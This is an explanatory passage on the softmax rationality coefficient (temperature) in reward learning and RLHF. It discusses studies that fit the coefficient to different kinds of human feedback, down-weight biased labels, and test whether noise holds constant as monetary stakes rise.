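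Jeon and colleagues derive this rule for a person who settles for an average reward within ε of the best available. The softmax is the most random way of choosing that achieves this average. A larger ε gives a lower coefficient. This gives the coefficient a clear interpretation, but ε is in units of reward. With two options worth 1 and 0, a person with τ = 1 falls short of the best by 0.27 on average. If the options are worth 10 and 0, the same choice probabilities mean a shortfall of 2.7 and a τ of 10.

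The coefficient also differs from accuracy, because accuracy depends on how many options there are. With τ = 1 and one option better than the rest by 1, a person picks the best option 73% of the time from two options but only 23% of the time from ten. So someone who often makes mistakes when demonstrating a task, which involves many possible actions, may be just as rational in this sense as when they compare two finished attempts.

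#### Fitting the coefficient to each kind of feedback

Many researchers set the coefficient to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead fitted it separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. Their simulated people moved around a grid of colored squares, where each color gave a different reward. To measure the coefficient, the researchers first told each simulated person which reward to pursue. With four such rewards and five pieces of feedback on each, they could estimate the coefficient with an average error of about 0.05. They then used the estimate to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

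The fitted coefficient worked almost as well as the true one, and much better than the default of 1 when people were very noisy. Overestimating rationality did more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose the better of two options has a reward 1 higher and the person's true τ is 1, so they choose the worse option 27% of the time. A robot that assumes τ = 0.1 expects that mistake only once in 22,000 choices, so it would conclude from a single mistake that the worse option was better.

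Fitting the coefficient also helped with some systematic biases, although the softmax does not describe them exactly. With the default coefficient, the robot lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behavior when people were both shortsighted and overly focused on extreme rewards. It lost 11% with the fitted coefficient and 5% with a perfect model of the bias. For people who were too optimistic about outcomes, fitting made little difference.

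Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. To make the demonstrations hard, the program took six steps per second and kept sliding in the last direction if the person did not respond. Fitting the coefficient significantly improved the results for demonstrations, but not for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people is a small sample, and the 35 trials were not independent because each person contributed five.

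In these experiments, the known reward set the unit for the coefficient. Simulated rewards were lists of four numbers, one per color, whose squares summed to 1. Human participants saw the points for each color on screen, so a coefficient fitted to their choices is measured per displayed point. It measures noise alone only if people cared about the points exactly as instructed. A participant who found the game boring could get a low coefficient without being careless by nature. The ratio between one person's coefficients for comparisons and demonstrations is more robust, as long as the points mattered equally to that person in both tasks.

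The fixed length of the rewards also explains why a wrong coefficient did so much damage. Skalse and Abate proved that assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, but a reward whose length must be 1 can't be rescaled. The robot could therefore fit a careless demonstration only by changing its estimate of which colors were good. A reward model in RLHF has no fixed length, so its scale can compensate for a single wrong coefficient, but not for a wrong ratio between the coefficients for different kinds of feedback.

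### Changing the coefficient to offset bias

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) propose a separate rationality coefficient for every comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the labeler's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as relying too much on the first number they saw, and the coefficient is sigmoid(k·(θ − D)). On their larger data set, which covers 29 kinds of bias, they set k to 30 and θ to 0.4. This gives a coefficient of 0.95 when D is 30% but only 0.05 when D is 50%, so the method nearly deletes the comparisons that look biased.

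In the constructed training data, three labels favored the biased answer to each question for every one that favored the correct answer. Training with a coefficient of 1 for every comparison reduced the model's accuracy on test questions from 42% to about 2%. Fixed coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about equally badly, as did random ones. With the coefficient set by the bias estimate, the model answered 68% correctly.

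These results make sense once relative weights are separated from overall scale. Let d be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, c the coefficient for the correct label and c′ the coefficient for each biased label. The loss for one question is

−log sigmoid(c·d) − 3·log sigmoid(−c′·d).

The loss is convex and its slope at d = 0 is (3c′ − c)/2, so the best d is positive only if c is more than three times c′. Multiplying both coefficients by a constant doesn't change this condition, but it divides the best d by that constant.

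| c | c′ | Best lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −11.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.68 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 3.36 |

No fixed coefficient can therefore reverse the order of the answers. Horter and colleagues also tested this on a smaller data set. When the coefficient depended only on the question, so that the correct and biased labels for a question shared one value, accuracy was 9%, about the same as with a coefficient of 1. When it depended on the answer the labeler chose, accuracy was 55%. The test set had only 21 questions, but the difference is large and matches the algebra.

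The reward's overall scale can still matter elsewhere in their training program. They trained the model with GRPO, which usually removes the reward's scale, but they also added 2 points for an answer the program could read and subtracted 2 for one it could not. If the reward model fully fit the labels, a fixed coefficient of 1 would give scores of about 0.55 for the biased answer and −0.55 for the correct one. With the 2-point bonus, the correct answer would still score higher than an unreadable one. With a fixed coefficient of 0.1, the correct answer would score −5.5, and the bonus would raise its total only to −3.5, which is worse than the −2 for an unreadable answer.

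The improvement is good evidence that discounting suspect labels helps when something else can identify them. It is not evidence that people are less "rational" on these comparisons, in the sense of having a higher τ. A softmax chooser never picks the worse of two options more than half the time at any temperature, but the constructed labels favored the worse answer 75% of the time. The information about which answer was correct came from the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points relative to the model trained with a coefficient of 1. For the four kinds where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point.

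### Testing a temperature by raising the stakes

An absolute claim about noise is strongest when researchers measure τ in an outside unit such as dollars and assume that a payoff's value is proportional to its size. This temperature still combines noise with how much a person cares about money, but it gives a testable prediction. If τ stays fixed when the stakes double, the log-odds of picking the better option should double. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time when it is worth $1 more should pick it 88% of the time when it is worth $2 more.

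Economists have tested a version of this prediction in games. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the softmax rule in response to the other player's noisy choices. Multiplying all payoffs changes both players' behavior, so the log-odds need not grow in exact proportion, but the model still predicts systematic changes. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) tested this in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, using games with two options per player where the standard equilibrium requires both players to randomize. They found little support for the predicted effects of payoff size. Allowing for differences between players made their model fit significantly better.

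*Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games* (2018) reports a similar result for a wider range of games. Ninety-four people made one choice in each of 12 games with three or four options. About half played for up to £5 and the rest for up to £25, and each person received the payoff from one randomly selected game. The distribution of choices did not differ significantly between the two groups in any game.

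If the temperature were fixed in pounds, raising the stakes would greatly change how often people choose each option. Suppose people choose one option over another 70% of the time at the lower stakes, and the other player's behavior stays the same. The table shows what different assumptions predict when all payoffs are five times as large.

| How people value money | Noise | Choices of the better option |
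|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | Fixed | 99% |
| By its square root | Fixed | 87% |
| By its logarithm (positive payoffs only) | Fixed | 70% |
| In proportion to the amount | Five times as large | 70% |

With about 47 people per group, the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not a jump from 70% to 99%. The results therefore count against the combination of proportional value and fixed noise, but they don't show which of the two assumptions is wrong, because the predicted choices are the same in the last two rows. Players may also have used simple rules, such as aiming for the highest number in the grid, which lead to the same choices at any stakes.

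Evidence from other tasks is similar, though not entirely negative. *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games* summarizes Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's review of 74 experiments, in which larger payments usually had no effect on average performance. When they did have an effect, they most often made responses less variable, as a fixed temperature predicts. Whether people were paid at all also seemed to matter more than how much they were paid.

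A temperature in money can thus describe choices well at the stakes where researchers measured it and still not apply at other stakes. If an experiment with payoffs of up to £5 gives a τ of £1, the 2018 results suggest that a model treating value as proportional to money would give a τ of roughly £5 with payoffs of up to £25. In such cases it is more useful to report τ as a share of the largest payoff, here 20%, along with the payoffs and the observed choice probabilities.
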